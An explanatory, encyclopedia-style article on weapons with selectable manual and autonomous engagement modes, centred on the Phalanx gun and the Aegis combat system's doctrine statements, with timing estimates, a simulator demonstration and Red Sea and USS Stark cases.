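# Weapons with selectable human-controlled and autonomous engagement modes

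## What an engagement mode is

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. In its manual setting, the gun's computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the gun fires only if an operator presses a button. In its automatic setting, the same computer picks the target, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Both settings use the same radar and gun. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file on the weapon, lists the functions that Phalanx performs autonomously, from search to kill assessment. In the manual setting, a person takes over one of those functions, opening fire.

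An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to attack to the assessment of the result. An engagement mode is a setting that determines which steps of an engagement the machine performs and which need a person. Several weapons in service offer this choice. Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, lets a captain decide which objects its computer may attack. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, can home on a target that a person has marked or search for one with its own radar. The Israeli Harpy family consists of loitering munitions, expendable aircraft that carry a warhead and circle an area until they dive on a target. Only some versions have an operator. Analysts disagree about how much the Russian Lancet drone can do alone.

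Weapons with selectable modes are common. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found 154 military systems in which software did some of the targeting. Of these, 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. They generally have several modes, and crews use the autonomous one only when an attack would arrive too fast for a person to respond.

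### The steps of an engagement

Militaries usually describe an attack as part of a longer chain of steps, because much of the work comes before the decision to attack. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) uses the American term "detect-to-engage" sequence. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses another military breakdown with six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Dividing the chain into nine steps is more useful for comparing modes, because two modes of one weapon may differ at only one step.

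| Step | What the machine may do | What a person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sweep an area with radar, a camera or another sensor | Choose the area and the time |
| Detect | Pick a signal out of the background | Notice an object on a screen |
| Track | Follow the object and estimate its position, speed and course | Keep a camera or cursor on it |
| Classify | Compare its signature with a stored library and label it | Judge what it is from the image or the wider situation |
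| Rank | Order the tracks by preset rules | Change the order or exempt a track |
| Assign a weapon | Match a gun or missile to the track | Pick the weapon |
| Fire | Attack when preset conditions hold | Approve the attack, forbid it or halt it |
| Guide | Steer the munition with its own sensor | Steer it by radio, mark the target with a laser, or call the attack off |
| Assess | Measure whether the target is still there | Look at the result and decide whether to attack again |

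A track is an object that a sensor has detected and is following. Classification usually depends on automatic target recognition, software that labels objects in sensor data as types of target. As SIPRI described it in 2017, the software matched an object's signature against templates: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, sound for a submarine. A match identifies the type of object but does not establish that a particular tank is hostile or that no civilians are next to it.

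Calling a whole weapon "autonomous" conveys little, because a person and a machine can divide the steps in many ways. Lundgren and Wood would apply the label to functions instead, and they point out that some functions matter more than others. A machine that follows a target a person has already identified raises fewer problems than one that finds a target for a person to follow.

The order of the steps can also change. A gun crew searches for a target before firing, whereas the crew of a loitering munition launches it before search, detection and classification, which all happen in flight. The launch of such a weapon is therefore a poor indicator of when the decision to attack is made. The firing step is the moment when the weapon is committed to one target, which happens when a gun fires its first round, a missile is launched at an aircraft the pilot has picked, or a loitering munition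 starts its dive.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual three categories describe human control over the firing step. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without approval and nobody can stop it after its release. Phalanx has a human in the loop in manual mode and a human on the loop in automatic mode with an operator at the panel.

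Approving an attack can involve much judgement or little. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range without ever seeing it, even in an image. The pilot decides from a computer's report of a radar contact, the contact's height and speed, its response, if any, to an electronic identification request, and a general sense of the situation. The pilot is still in the loop because the aircraft launches no missile until the pilot has decided to attack that contact. Being in the loop does not require the ability to reverse that decision after launch. Some missiles accept a new target in flight and others cannot be recalled, but a person may have approved the attack in either case.

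A supervisor on the loop needs awareness of the situation, enough time to step in and a working means of doing so, according to *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Time usually runs short. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew of a fast defensive weapon may be unable to prevent a mistaken attack, although they can still shut the weapon down before the next one. Supervision can therefore often prevent only a repeat of the mistake. ARI, an American policy group, went further in April 2026, arguing that under realistic conditions this kind of supervision turns into rubber-stamping.

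Because of such doubts, writers use the same terms differently. An encyclopedia-style entry on lethal autonomous weapons, *Warfare* (2026), calls on-the-loop systems "semi-autonomous" and groups Phalanx with the out-of-the-loop systems, on the grounds that a human's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. Scharre and Horowitz use "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human *in* the loop. A reader could mistake this difference in terminology for a disagreement about how Phalanx works. It is clearer to classify systems by whether they have a supervisor and a stop control, and to assess separately, with evidence, how effective these are.

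### Choosing a target, firing and steering

People discussing these weapons often conflate three acts that different people or machines can perform: choosing the target, firing, and steering the munition to the target in the last seconds of flight, which is called terminal guidance. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. It treats terminal guidance onto a target that an operator has already selected as a separate function.

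An early homing torpedo, the German Zaunkönig of the Second World War, shows why the separation is worth keeping. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on a seeker, the sensor that finds a target and guides the weapon to it. Two underwater microphones picked up the noise of a ship's propeller, and the torpedo turned towards the sound. The submarine's crew did not steer it, but they had found the ship, chosen it and aimed at it, and the torpedo would have been wasted if they had launched it into empty sea.

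The same reasoning applies to "fire-and-forget", a term for missiles that need no help from the launcher after release. The term describes only what the crew does after firing. Some fire-and-forget missiles lock onto the target before launch, so the person knows exactly which object the seeker is following. Others fly to a point in space, switch on the seeker there and attack whatever fits their parameters. With these, the link between the person's choice and the missile's behaviour depends on procedure, because the pilot has to launch so that only the intended target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The directive counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that maximise the likelihood that the seeker detects only selected targets.

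Some critics reply that a seeker selects a target whenever it picks an object out of its field of view, whatever the pilot had in mind. Scharre and Horowitz answer that, by this definition, autonomous weapons are about seventy years old and the whole debate is unnecessary. Their answer shows that the broad definition is inconvenient, but not how often a seeker locks onto something other than what the pilot intended, which is what one would want to know about a missile that locks on after launch.

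Flight time strongly affects whether a person or the weapon selects the specific target. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of HARM, an American anti-radar missile that stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. It doesn't have time to search for a radar, so the crew must know of one before launch. A loitering munition may carry a seeker no more sophisticated than HARM's, but it can search for hours, so its crew can launch it without a particular radar in mind. In that case, the crew chooses a type of target and an area, and the munition selects the specific target.

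Some weapons fall between these cases because their users choose a group of targets. The CBU-105, an American bomb that Work describes, glides to a formation of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds its own vehicle. A person chooses the formation but not the individual vehicles. Under the directive this is still human selection, because a particular formation of tanks is a specific group, whereas a model of tank is only a class. This distinction is defensible, but it depends on how close together the vehicles are and how much the crew knows about what else is there. By Work's figures, the bomb covers 1,500 by 500 feet at its best setting, and up to 15 acres if it releases the submunitions from higher up.

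"Automatic" causes a different confusion, between a machine's complexity and human control over it. Engineers often call simple machines "automatic", more complex rule-following machines "automated", and machines whose behaviour is hard to predict from their code "autonomous". Scharre and Horowitz stress that complexity is independent of control. A landmine is simple, but nobody chooses its victim, while a missile with a complex seeker may be limited to striking the tank a soldier selected.

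### When somebody fixes the mode

Crews can change some settings during a fight. A Phalanx operator can switch from manual to automatic and back. Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system can also return quickly to human control. Work notes that this matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. Lundgren and Wood imagine an armed drone on a reconnaissance flight whose overseers find an enemy position and switch the drone to a mode that allows strikes. A single setting may govern more than one weapon. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors and defences, can recommend an action to the operators or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam radars and launch decoys.

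The crew of a munition without a radio link must set its search area, search time and target classes by launch, because they cannot change them afterwards. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a period after deployment in which the weapon can apply force without a person's direct approval. The length of this period matters a great deal because the crew has to predict conditions in the search area, and a road that was empty of civilians at launch may not be empty an hour later.

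Other choices belong to the designer or the buyer. LOCAAS was an American loitering munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. A radio link would have let operators intervene during a long search, but it would also have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. Pentagon leaders worried about unintended attacks and never fielded the weapon. Buyers can now also add functions. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" for precise targeting after a drone has lost its link, one of several products that *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) discusses.

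Autonomy that activates when the link is lost is hard to assign to just one of the three times. The maker builds it in and the crew may enable it before take-off, but the enemy usually triggers it by jamming the signal.

### Latent autonomy

A weapon has latent autonomy if it can, or nearly can, select and attack targets without a person but is not currently doing so. A Phalanx in manual mode is the clearest example, because the operator only has to change the setting. "Nearly" covers harder cases, such as a drone that can recognise vehicles in its video and steer itself into one that its operator has picked. It may lack only a rule that lets it start the dive without the operator's command. Closing that gap could take a line of code or years of testing, depending on how reliably the drone can tell a tank from a tractor.

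Whether a weapon with a manual setting counts as autonomous matters legally. The ICRC (2026) and many governments classify a weapon by what it can do once activated, so it still counts when set to manual. Lundgren and Wood would classify it by what its designers built it to do when working properly, so an armed drone stays in the category even if it breaks down or is only flying reconnaissance. That rule is sensible for anyone who has the design documents, but outsiders generally have only a data sheet, some wreckage or a film of a strike, and the film looks much the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

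A working automatic setting is good evidence that the maker has linked the steps from search to firing. It is weaker evidence that the weapon attacks the right targets. SIPRI reported in 2017 that target recognition software made significantly more false detections in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. The lack of an automatic setting is hard to interpret, because the weapon may be incapable of attacking alone, or its maker may have left the last step to a person because of law, policy or a customer's preference. SIPRI had this problem with 31 of the 154 systems it studied, mostly air defences. It could establish that the software advised a human operator, but not whether it could also attack without one.

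## Aegis: rules the captain switches on

Aegis follows written rules that the captain switches on, and each rule can give the computer a different degree of autonomy. One rule may let the computer fire at cruise missiles by itself, while another requires a sailor's approval before it fires at an aircraft. An Aegis ship can therefore be in several engagement modes at once, whereas a Phalanx operator changes one setting for one gun.

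The Navy publishes only the outline of this arrangement. Most of the public detail comes from Captain Pete Galluch, then head of the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia. He explained the rules to Paul Scharre, co-author of the 2015 introduction to autonomy discussed above, and had sailors demonstrate them in a simulator. Scharre published an account in 2018. Navy documents and an interview with a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software, broadly support that account but complicate it in places.

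### From the radar to the missile

The chain starts with a radar called SPY, which automatically detects objects and starts tracking them. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time.

The tracks go to a computer called Command and Decision, which controls the radar and the weapons. The crew or the computer gives each track an identity: friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. A rule about hostile tracks will apply to any track labeled hostile.

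People do much of the labelling. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models the 11 sailors and officers who handle air defence on an Aegis cruiser protecting an aircraft carrier and its escorts. One sends electronic identification requests to unknown aircraft and warns them when told to. A tactical action officer makes the major decisions, including what a contact is and whether to release weapons. The missile systems supervisor fires the missiles, but only under orders.

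Once the ship is going to attack a track, software matches a weapon to it. In *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, a 2021 interview in The War Zone, Lockheed Martin director Rich Calabrese said the software has to weigh firing a long-range missile early against waiting, including which weapons would be left if the ship waited.

Many types of missile still depend on the ship after launch. A separate system, the Mark 99, points a narrow radio beam at the target to give the missile a strong signal to home on. An engineer quoted in *Like a high beam in the dark* (Watermolen, 2025) compares the SPY radar to a car's ordinary headlights and the Mark 99 to its high beams. A cruiser has four of these illuminators and a destroyer has three, which limits how many such missiles can be in the last part of their flight at once. Newer missiles such as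 the SM-6 carry their own radar, which eases this limit. Even when a ship no longer needs human approval for each shot, it still has a limited number of beams and missiles.

### Four settings

Aegis has four settings for attacking a track. They differ mainly in who or what produces the firing solution (the calculations and assignments a missile needs before launch) and whether a person has to act before the missile launches.

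| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before launch | Control over firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Follows the tracks and supports the crew's work | Choose the track, work through the firing solution and fire | In the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Finish the preparation and fire | In the loop |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Take a positive action to fire | In the loop |
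| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires at any track that meets the rule | Nothing, though a person can intervene to stop the attack | On the loop |

The name "Auto SM" is misleading because a sailor still has to press the fire button after the computer has brought the attack to the point of launch. "SM" stands for Standard Missile, the family of missiles that Aegis ships use against aircraft and other missiles. Navy air-defence specialists were already using the terms Auto SM and Auto-Special in these two senses in 2003. The difference between Semi-Auto and Auto SM is less clear to outsiders. Scharre reports that Auto SM automates more of the process, but he does not list the extra steps.

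Manual mode is also partly automated. Before the crew acts, the radar has found the object and the computer has estimated where it is going. The crew then chooses which track to engage, prepares the shot and launches the missile.

Three of the four settings keep a human in the loop, and most of the automation is added within those three. Moving from Manual to Auto SM transfers a good deal of work to the computer, while moving from Auto SM to Auto-Special removes only the human act of pressing the fire button. The earlier transfers may still affect how well a person judges whether to press it. A team that has spent half a minute building a firing solution has had to look at the track repeatedly, while someone who receives a finished solution may have looked at it only once.

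Galluch and Calabrese differ on how much of this automation crews should use. Galluch wanted a person in the loop as much as possible and described Auto-Special as a setting for a "kill or be killed" situation. Calabrese told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously from the beginning, and that how far it does so depends on how much crews trust it. Calabrese thinks attacks now happen so fast that there is really no time for an operator in the loop. Sailors would instead know what the system was doing and why, and would practise "command by negation", in which the action goes ahead unless someone forbids it, much as it does in Auto-Special.

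Lockheed Martin sells the automation, and Galluch trained the officers who would be held responsible for a wrong shot, so neither is a neutral witness. They were also talking about somewhat different things. Calabrese's remarks covered allocating radar time and matching weapons to targets as well as the launch, and few people would insist on human approval for every radar beam. Lockheed has also been adding algorithms that show operators a probability or a reason for the computer's choice. This information could make a veto better informed if the operator has time to read it.

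### Who writes the rules, and who may activate them

Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special take effect through doctrine statements, which are rules approved by the captain that specify which tracks the computer acts on and how far it takes the engagement. *Fire Control Systems*, an undated Navy training text, similarly explains, in more general terms, that operators set parameters and that the statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". Doctrine statements control the radar program and the weapons control program as well as Command and Decision.

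Some statements control identification and display rather than weapons. One kind makes the ship send identification requests to any aircraft within chosen distances and bearings. Another labels tracks by height, speed and course, typically to sort out airliners, which fly predictably. A third removes clutter, such as false radar returns, before it fills the screens. These statements determine what the crew sees and which labels the weapons rules use, so a mistake in an identification rule can affect missile engagements even if no one has changed a weapons rule.

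"Doctrine" is a confusing word here because militaries also use it for their general guidance on how to fight. In Military Times' *What the Navy is learning from its fight in the Red Sea* (2024), one expert reported having no idea what doctrine American ships were following, referring to how many missiles a ship fires at each target.

Work on a ship's weapons rules begins months before it sails. The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis form a doctrine review board, which considers the ship's likely missions, the intelligence on its opponents, and the region. The board recommends a set of statements, and the captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one bound for the western Pacific, since Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, chose among a handful of modes whose rules other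 people had written years earlier.

Because each statement has its own setting, a captain can apply Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. Crews can activate statements one at a time or in packages. Non-saturation packages are for when the crew has time to examine each possible threat, and saturation packages are for attacks with more incoming weapons than the operators can handle. Galluch tested how the saturation statements overlapped and kept them grouped behind one button. The tests matter because two sensible rules may cover the same track but prescribe different actions.

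Testing continues after the ship arrives. One of the crew's first jobs in a new area is to run the weapons rules with the weapons disabled and see whether ordinary traffic would trigger them. This can reveal a rule that would fire on a scheduled airliner, but not one that would fire only on something that didn't happen to be flying that week.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that power in advance to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in writing, as part of official orders. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before taking command of the destroyer USS Ramage, so the authority normally rests with someone who has worked around the system for much of their career. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, also describes doctrine as something people insert into the system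 manually. It covers the ship's first response to an expected threat and requires the manuals to explain how doctrine adjusts and selects the automated reactions.

The weapons rules are off during ordinary sailing. Galluch was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no active doctrine, as long as tested doctrine statements were ready to use. A crew can activate them within seconds of an order, so an Aegis ship on a quiet patrol can still switch to autonomous operation almost immediately.

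Galluch said the crew can't stay in Manual all the time, even though they can fire quickly that way, because the watch is too small. Its ten or twelve people can handle one or two missiles manually, but they may miss something if cruise missiles arrive from several directions while they are also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats.

It is unclear how well crews prepare for that situation. In *War is Not Fought in a Vacuum*, an article from Galluch's old school, Timberlake (2021) complained that the Navy's publications and procedures trained crews to face one threat from one direction on a fine day in open ocean, when an opponent might fire hundreds of missiles from three directions. The school had just introduced a nine-week course for tactical action officers in response. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, adds that frequent software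 updates force crews to keep relearning the system, and that scripted training can hide a loss of technical skill. Both criticisms apply particularly to doctrine statements, because the quality of the rules a crew writes depends on how well it understands the system and anticipates the attack.

### Two rules and three tracks

The following example is invented. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from any real ship. Suppose that a captain has activated two rules:

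- **Rule A, set to Auto-Special:** *if* a track is below 100 feet, is faster than 400 knots, is heading for the ship from less than 15 nautical miles away and has not given a friendly electronic reply, *then* fire at it.
- **Rule B, set to Auto SM:** *if* a track has the label "hostile", is less than 40 nautical miles away and is coming closer, *then* prepare a missile and wait for a person to fire.

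Three objects are approaching the ship.

| Track | Height | Speed | Distance | Label | Friendly reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 20 feet | 600 knots | 12 nautical miles | Unknown | No | Meets Rule A; the computer fires unless someone stops it |
| Airliner | 30,000 feet | 450 knots | 30 nautical miles | Neutral | No | Meets neither rule |
| Friendly helicopter | 80 feet | 120 knots | 5 nautical miles | Friendly | Yes | Meets neither rule |

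The missile meets Rule A although nobody has identified it. The rule depends only on behaviour because a crew with about a minute before impact shouldn't have to classify the missile first. If an operator then marks the missile as hostile, it also meets Rule B, which requires the computer to wait. The crew needs to know from testing which rule prevails.

The airliner's height and distance keep it outside Rule A, but only its "neutral" label keeps it outside Rule B. If an operator changes that label to "hostile", as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes in effect did with an Iranian airliner in 1988, the computer will prepare a missile. Under Auto SM, one more person must then approve the launch and could catch the mistake. Had the captain set Rule B to Auto-Special, the missile would launch unless somebody noticed the mistake in time.

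The helicopter doesn't meet two of Rule A's conditions, because it flies too slowly and sends a friendly reply. Suppose the captain receives an intelligence warning about slow attack drones and lowers the speed in Rule A from 400 knots to 80. The change is reasonable, but now only the friendly reply keeps the rule from applying to the helicopter. If the transponder that sends the reply breaks down on the way home, the computer will fire at the helicopter. The captain could add an exception for tracks labelled friendly, but would then again depend on the labels being correct.

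The missile system itself may have a further safeguard. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, describes an encrypted identification request that is sent automatically before any missile shot. If the target returns a valid friendly reply, the system blocks the shot. This interlock would work in every mode, but it would not protect a helicopter whose transponder had failed, and an opinion piece is weak evidence for such a technical detail. The Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets in December 2024, and Navy investigators put most of the blame on the captain's own decision to engage, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

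### The Fire Inhibit Switch

Aegis has a better-documented interlock in the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key-operated hardware cut-out. None of the ship's weapons can fire until someone inserts the key, which turns on a red light, and the tactical action officer turns it to the right, which changes the light to green. Galluch explained that while the switch is on red, no voltage can reach the missile to ignite it. In that state, the crew can therefore activate every rule on the ship, including Auto-Special, and watch what the computer would do.

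The switch is separate from the engagement mode, and a description of an Aegis ship needs both. In Auto-Special, the ship will shoot at the next track to meet the rule if the key is on green, but it cannot shoot if the key is on red.

The key also gives broader approval than a fire button. Pressing the button in Auto SM approves an attack on one track, while turning the key to green under Auto-Special permits attacks on every track that meets an active rule, including tracks that have not appeared yet.

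### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch played the captain in the simulator, with qualified sailors at the same consoles they would use at sea. The Navy let Scharre report what happened but did not let him record the exact commands.

They began in Manual. A simulated track appeared, Galluch ordered the team to target it, and three sailors worked through the firing solution, calling out each step as they completed it. The tactical action officer turned the key to green, Galluch gave the order, and a sailor pressed the button. The whole process took well under a minute by Scharre's watch. The officer then turned the key back to red.

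In Semi-Auto, where Command and Decision produced part of the solution, the time to fire fell by more than half. The team then moved to Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't give a time for that mode.

For Auto-Special, the rule was active before the track appeared, but the key was on red. When the track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and a few seconds later a sailor announced that missiles were away. The officer immediately turned the key back to red. Scharre found a sailor with a hand on the control that disabled the weapons, though he had expected the sailors to sit back and watch.

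In a final run, the computer fired under Auto-Special and Galluch ordered the crew to abort. Someone pressed a button, and the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight within a few seconds. The button gives a supervisor a second chance that a gun's operator lacks, because a shell cannot be stopped once fired. That chance is better at long range, where the missile flies for longer. Against a target a few miles away, the crew would have little time to notice the error, decide to abort and press the button.

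At 600 knots, the sea-skimming missile in the invented example covers ten nautical miles a minute, so from 12 miles away it hits the ship in 72 seconds. This rough calculation assumes that a launch takes 50 seconds in Manual, 20 in Semi-Auto and 5 in Auto-Special, figures that fit Scharre's description but are more exact than anything he reports. When the ship's own missile leaves, the attacker is about 3.7 miles away in Manual, 8.7 in Semi-Auto and 11.2 in Auto-Special. Any of the three modes might be fast enough against a single attacker.

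If four missiles arrived together and the crew handled them one at a time, it would fire only once in Manual before they hit. In Semi-Auto it would fire three times, the last when its target was only two miles away. Auto-Special would fire at all four within 20 seconds. The setting makes a moderate difference against one missile and a very large one against several, which fits how Galluch divided the rules into non-saturation and saturation packages.

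The demonstration is weaker evidence about judgement, because Galluch had told the sailors that the track was a target and nothing else was happening. At sea, working out what an object is may take longer than preparing the shot. The specialists Calfee and Rowe interviewed estimated that an aggressive decision-maker would take up to 10 seconds to classify a contact, a balanced one up to 20 and a cautious one up to 30. These were estimates for a simulation, and nobody had measured the actual times. They suggest that a good part of the time Auto-Special saves comes from making that judgement in advance, when the captain approves the rule.

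In the Auto-Special run, the tactical action officer turned the key on Galluch's order after the track was on the screen, so a person in effect approved that attack, although the setting does not require it. Under a real saturation attack, the crew could hardly turn the key for each missile. They would have to leave it on green, and only then would they be purely on the loop. Scharre's observations are good evidence of how carefully the school teaches crews to handle Auto-Special, but they reveal little about supervising it when the key stays green.

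### The Red Sea fighting

In October 2023, American destroyers began shooting down missiles and drones fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. This was the most intense test Aegis crews had faced. The published accounts describe the targets at length but include very little about which engagement modes the crews used.

The destroyer USS Carney fought the first large engagement on October 19. U.S. Fleet Forces Command counted 15 drones and four cruise missiles shot down in ten hours. That averages one target every half hour, which is slow enough for Manual if they came singly, but some may have arrived close together. The Navy's account describes sailors startled by the sound of missiles leaving the ship, but does not give the Aegis setting.

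Ballistic missiles left far less time. In Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said these engagements took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. A Manual launch at the pace of the Dahlgren demonstration would probably take longer than nine seconds. Auto SM might be fast enough if a sailor was waiting with a finger on the button, and Auto-Special would be fast enough. So the crew very likely relied on one of the more automated settings for at least the fastest attacks. This inference depends on what Robertson counted as the start.

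Robertson's other remarks don't show whether crews pressed the button or let the computer fire. Task & Purpose quotes him on needing complete confidence in the tactical action officers, the watch teams and the systems, but that would be true either way. As of February 2024, the Navy had confirmed only one of the weapons its destroyers were using against Houthi attacks, the SM-2 missile, so its silence about software settings is unsurprising and doesn't indicate which ones crews used.

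Janes reported that specialists ashore, including tactics instructors, helped Carney use and adapt Aegis during the campaign. By March 2024, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024), the Navy's program office and Lockheed Martin were looking for fixes to put into software updates, and instructors were passing on new tactics to the next ships to deploy. Crews also record data from real engagements and send it to engineers at Dahlgren, and Watermolen reports that most changes to the Mark 99's program come from such findings. Galluch describes a ship that writes its own rules before it sails, but the advice behind those rules may come from a team thousands of miles away, even during the fight. A captain still has to approve the doctrine statements. It is not public whether the shore teams rewrote weapons rules for Carney or helped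 in other ways.

There is also no public measure of how reliably current versions pick the right targets. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reviewed the system for the 2025 fiscal year in *Aegis Modernization Program*. It classified its findings on the effectiveness of one recent version and had too little data to judge the others. In its unclassified findings, the office judged the recent version unsuitable for operations at present because of low reliability and availability. Testing also continued to find hardware and software problems in the SPY radar and the displays. A display fault would matter most in Auto-Special, because the supervisor relies on the displays to see that the computer is about to fire at the wrong track.

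In January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's last layer of defence, its Phalanx gun, shot it down. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely on Tuesday* (2024), Navy Times could not establish why the ship's other defences had not stopped it earlier.

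## Phalanx and other automatic guns

Phalanx was the last of Gravely's defences because it has the shortest effective range, about 1,500 metres, which a cruise missile covers in roughly five seconds. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy created the weapon to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. Yet the captain of the frigate USS Stark said in 1987 that his ship normally used the manual setting.

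The Navy and the manufacturers explain the modes fairly well, but the evidence on incidents is less complete. A long official investigation covers the attack on Stark. The other cases depend mostly on press reports, which tend to leave out the gun's mode.

### From search to kill assessment

The Phalanx mount carries one radar that searches for objects and another that tracks a single object precisely enough to aim at it. Many other close-in weapons divide these jobs among separate systems, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns. Phalanx does both from a single mount, without help from the rest of the ship.

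In automatic mode, Phalanx Block 1, which entered service in 1988, ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600. While the gun fires, the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim to bring the two together. The Federation of American Scientists page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* calls this closed-loop fire control. The computer stops firing once it assesses that the target is destroyed.

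The gun needs to stop firing promptly because its magazine holds only 1,550 rounds, which last 21 seconds at 4,500 rounds a minute, and reloading takes up to five minutes. A 100-round burst lasts 1.3 seconds, so a supervisor who needs two seconds to notice a wrong target and hit a switch can at best prevent the second burst.

Manual mode works the same way as automatic mode until the moment of firing, when an operator presses the button. The radar still aims the gun, much better than the operator could.

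The exact tests for classifying a track as a threat are not public, but broadly they concern speed, course and range. The computer uses successive radar measurements to work out whether an object is getting closer, how fast it is moving and how near to the ship it will pass. An object 5 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second is a threat if it is heading straight for the ship. If its course is 10 degrees off, it will pass almost 900 metres away, and the computer can ignore it unless it turns. A gull is too slow to be classified as a threat. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship may pass every test, because the tests are based only on movement and the gun cannot itself send an electronic identification request.

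Besides its manual and automatic modes, the gun has a standby state, in which the equipment has power but the gun is not ready to engage. A hold-fire command stops the gun from shooting while the radars keep tracking, which is useful when the ship's own helicopter is coming in to land. Hold-fire is an interlock, like the Aegis key, and is separate from the choice between manual and automatic. The person at the gun's panel might not be the one who makes that choice. In a later upgrade that FAS describes, the ship's command system controls the gun's mode and doctrine.

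Block 1B, which ships began to carry in 2000, added a thermal camera and a surface mode for small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. Speed and course are poor ways to tell whether these targets are hostile, since an attack boat and a fishing boat may both approach at 30 knots. An operator therefore decides what the object is from the camera picture, and a video tracker helps keep the gun on it. The operator usually has time to do this, because a boat doing 40 knots needs more than a minute to cross the gun's effective range and comes only about 60 metres closer in three seconds.

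### What an approval costs

Missiles leave much less time. If the gun detects one 5 kilometres away and an operator takes three seconds to approve the shot, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would reach the ship in about 17 seconds and cover 900 metres during the approval. This speed is realistic for the missiles that threatened Gravely, since Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives about 1,100 kilometres an hour, or 305 metres per second, for one Houthi type. A supersonic missile flying at 700 metres per second would arrive in about 7 seconds and cover 2,100 metres during the same approval.

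The gun needs time too. Crews can set it to fire two seconds after it detects a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). If the operator starts to decide only after those two seconds, the missile is at these distances when the gun can first shoot:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 4,400 m | 3,600 m |
| Manual, 3-second approval | 3,500 m | 1,500 m |
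| Manual, 10-second approval | 1,400 m | It has already hit the ship |

Whether the lost distance matters depends on the gun's range. The FAS page lists the range as classified, but NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres and a muzzle velocity of 1,113 metres per second. If the rounds kept that speed all the way, the gun would have to open fire when the slow missile was about 1,900 metres away, or the fast one about 2,400, for the first rounds to meet it at the edge of effective range. The operator could therefore take about eight seconds to approve firing at the slow missile, or 1.7 seconds for the fast one, without losing any of that range. After a three-second approval, the first rounds would meet the fast missile about 920 metres from the ship, leaving 1.3 seconds to destroy it instead of 2.1.

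Rounds slow down in flight, so the actual margins are shorter. But if the gun detects the missile earlier, at 9,100 metres, the range at which Block 1 ranks threats, the operator gains about 14 seconds against the slow missile and 6 against the fast one.

Three seconds is optimistic, though, because it assumes an operator who expects an attack, believes the computer's recommendation and already has a hand near the button. Calfee and Rowe's specialists allowed longer than that just to classify a contact. A second missile also reduces the margin, because one gun has to finish with the first before it can turn to the next. With an alert crew, manual mode can work almost as well as automatic against one subsonic missile, but it loses much of the gun's capability against a supersonic missile that appears late or several missiles together.

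### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew, and the ship never fired a weapon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, experts described Phalanx as the only system aboard that could stop a missile at close range.

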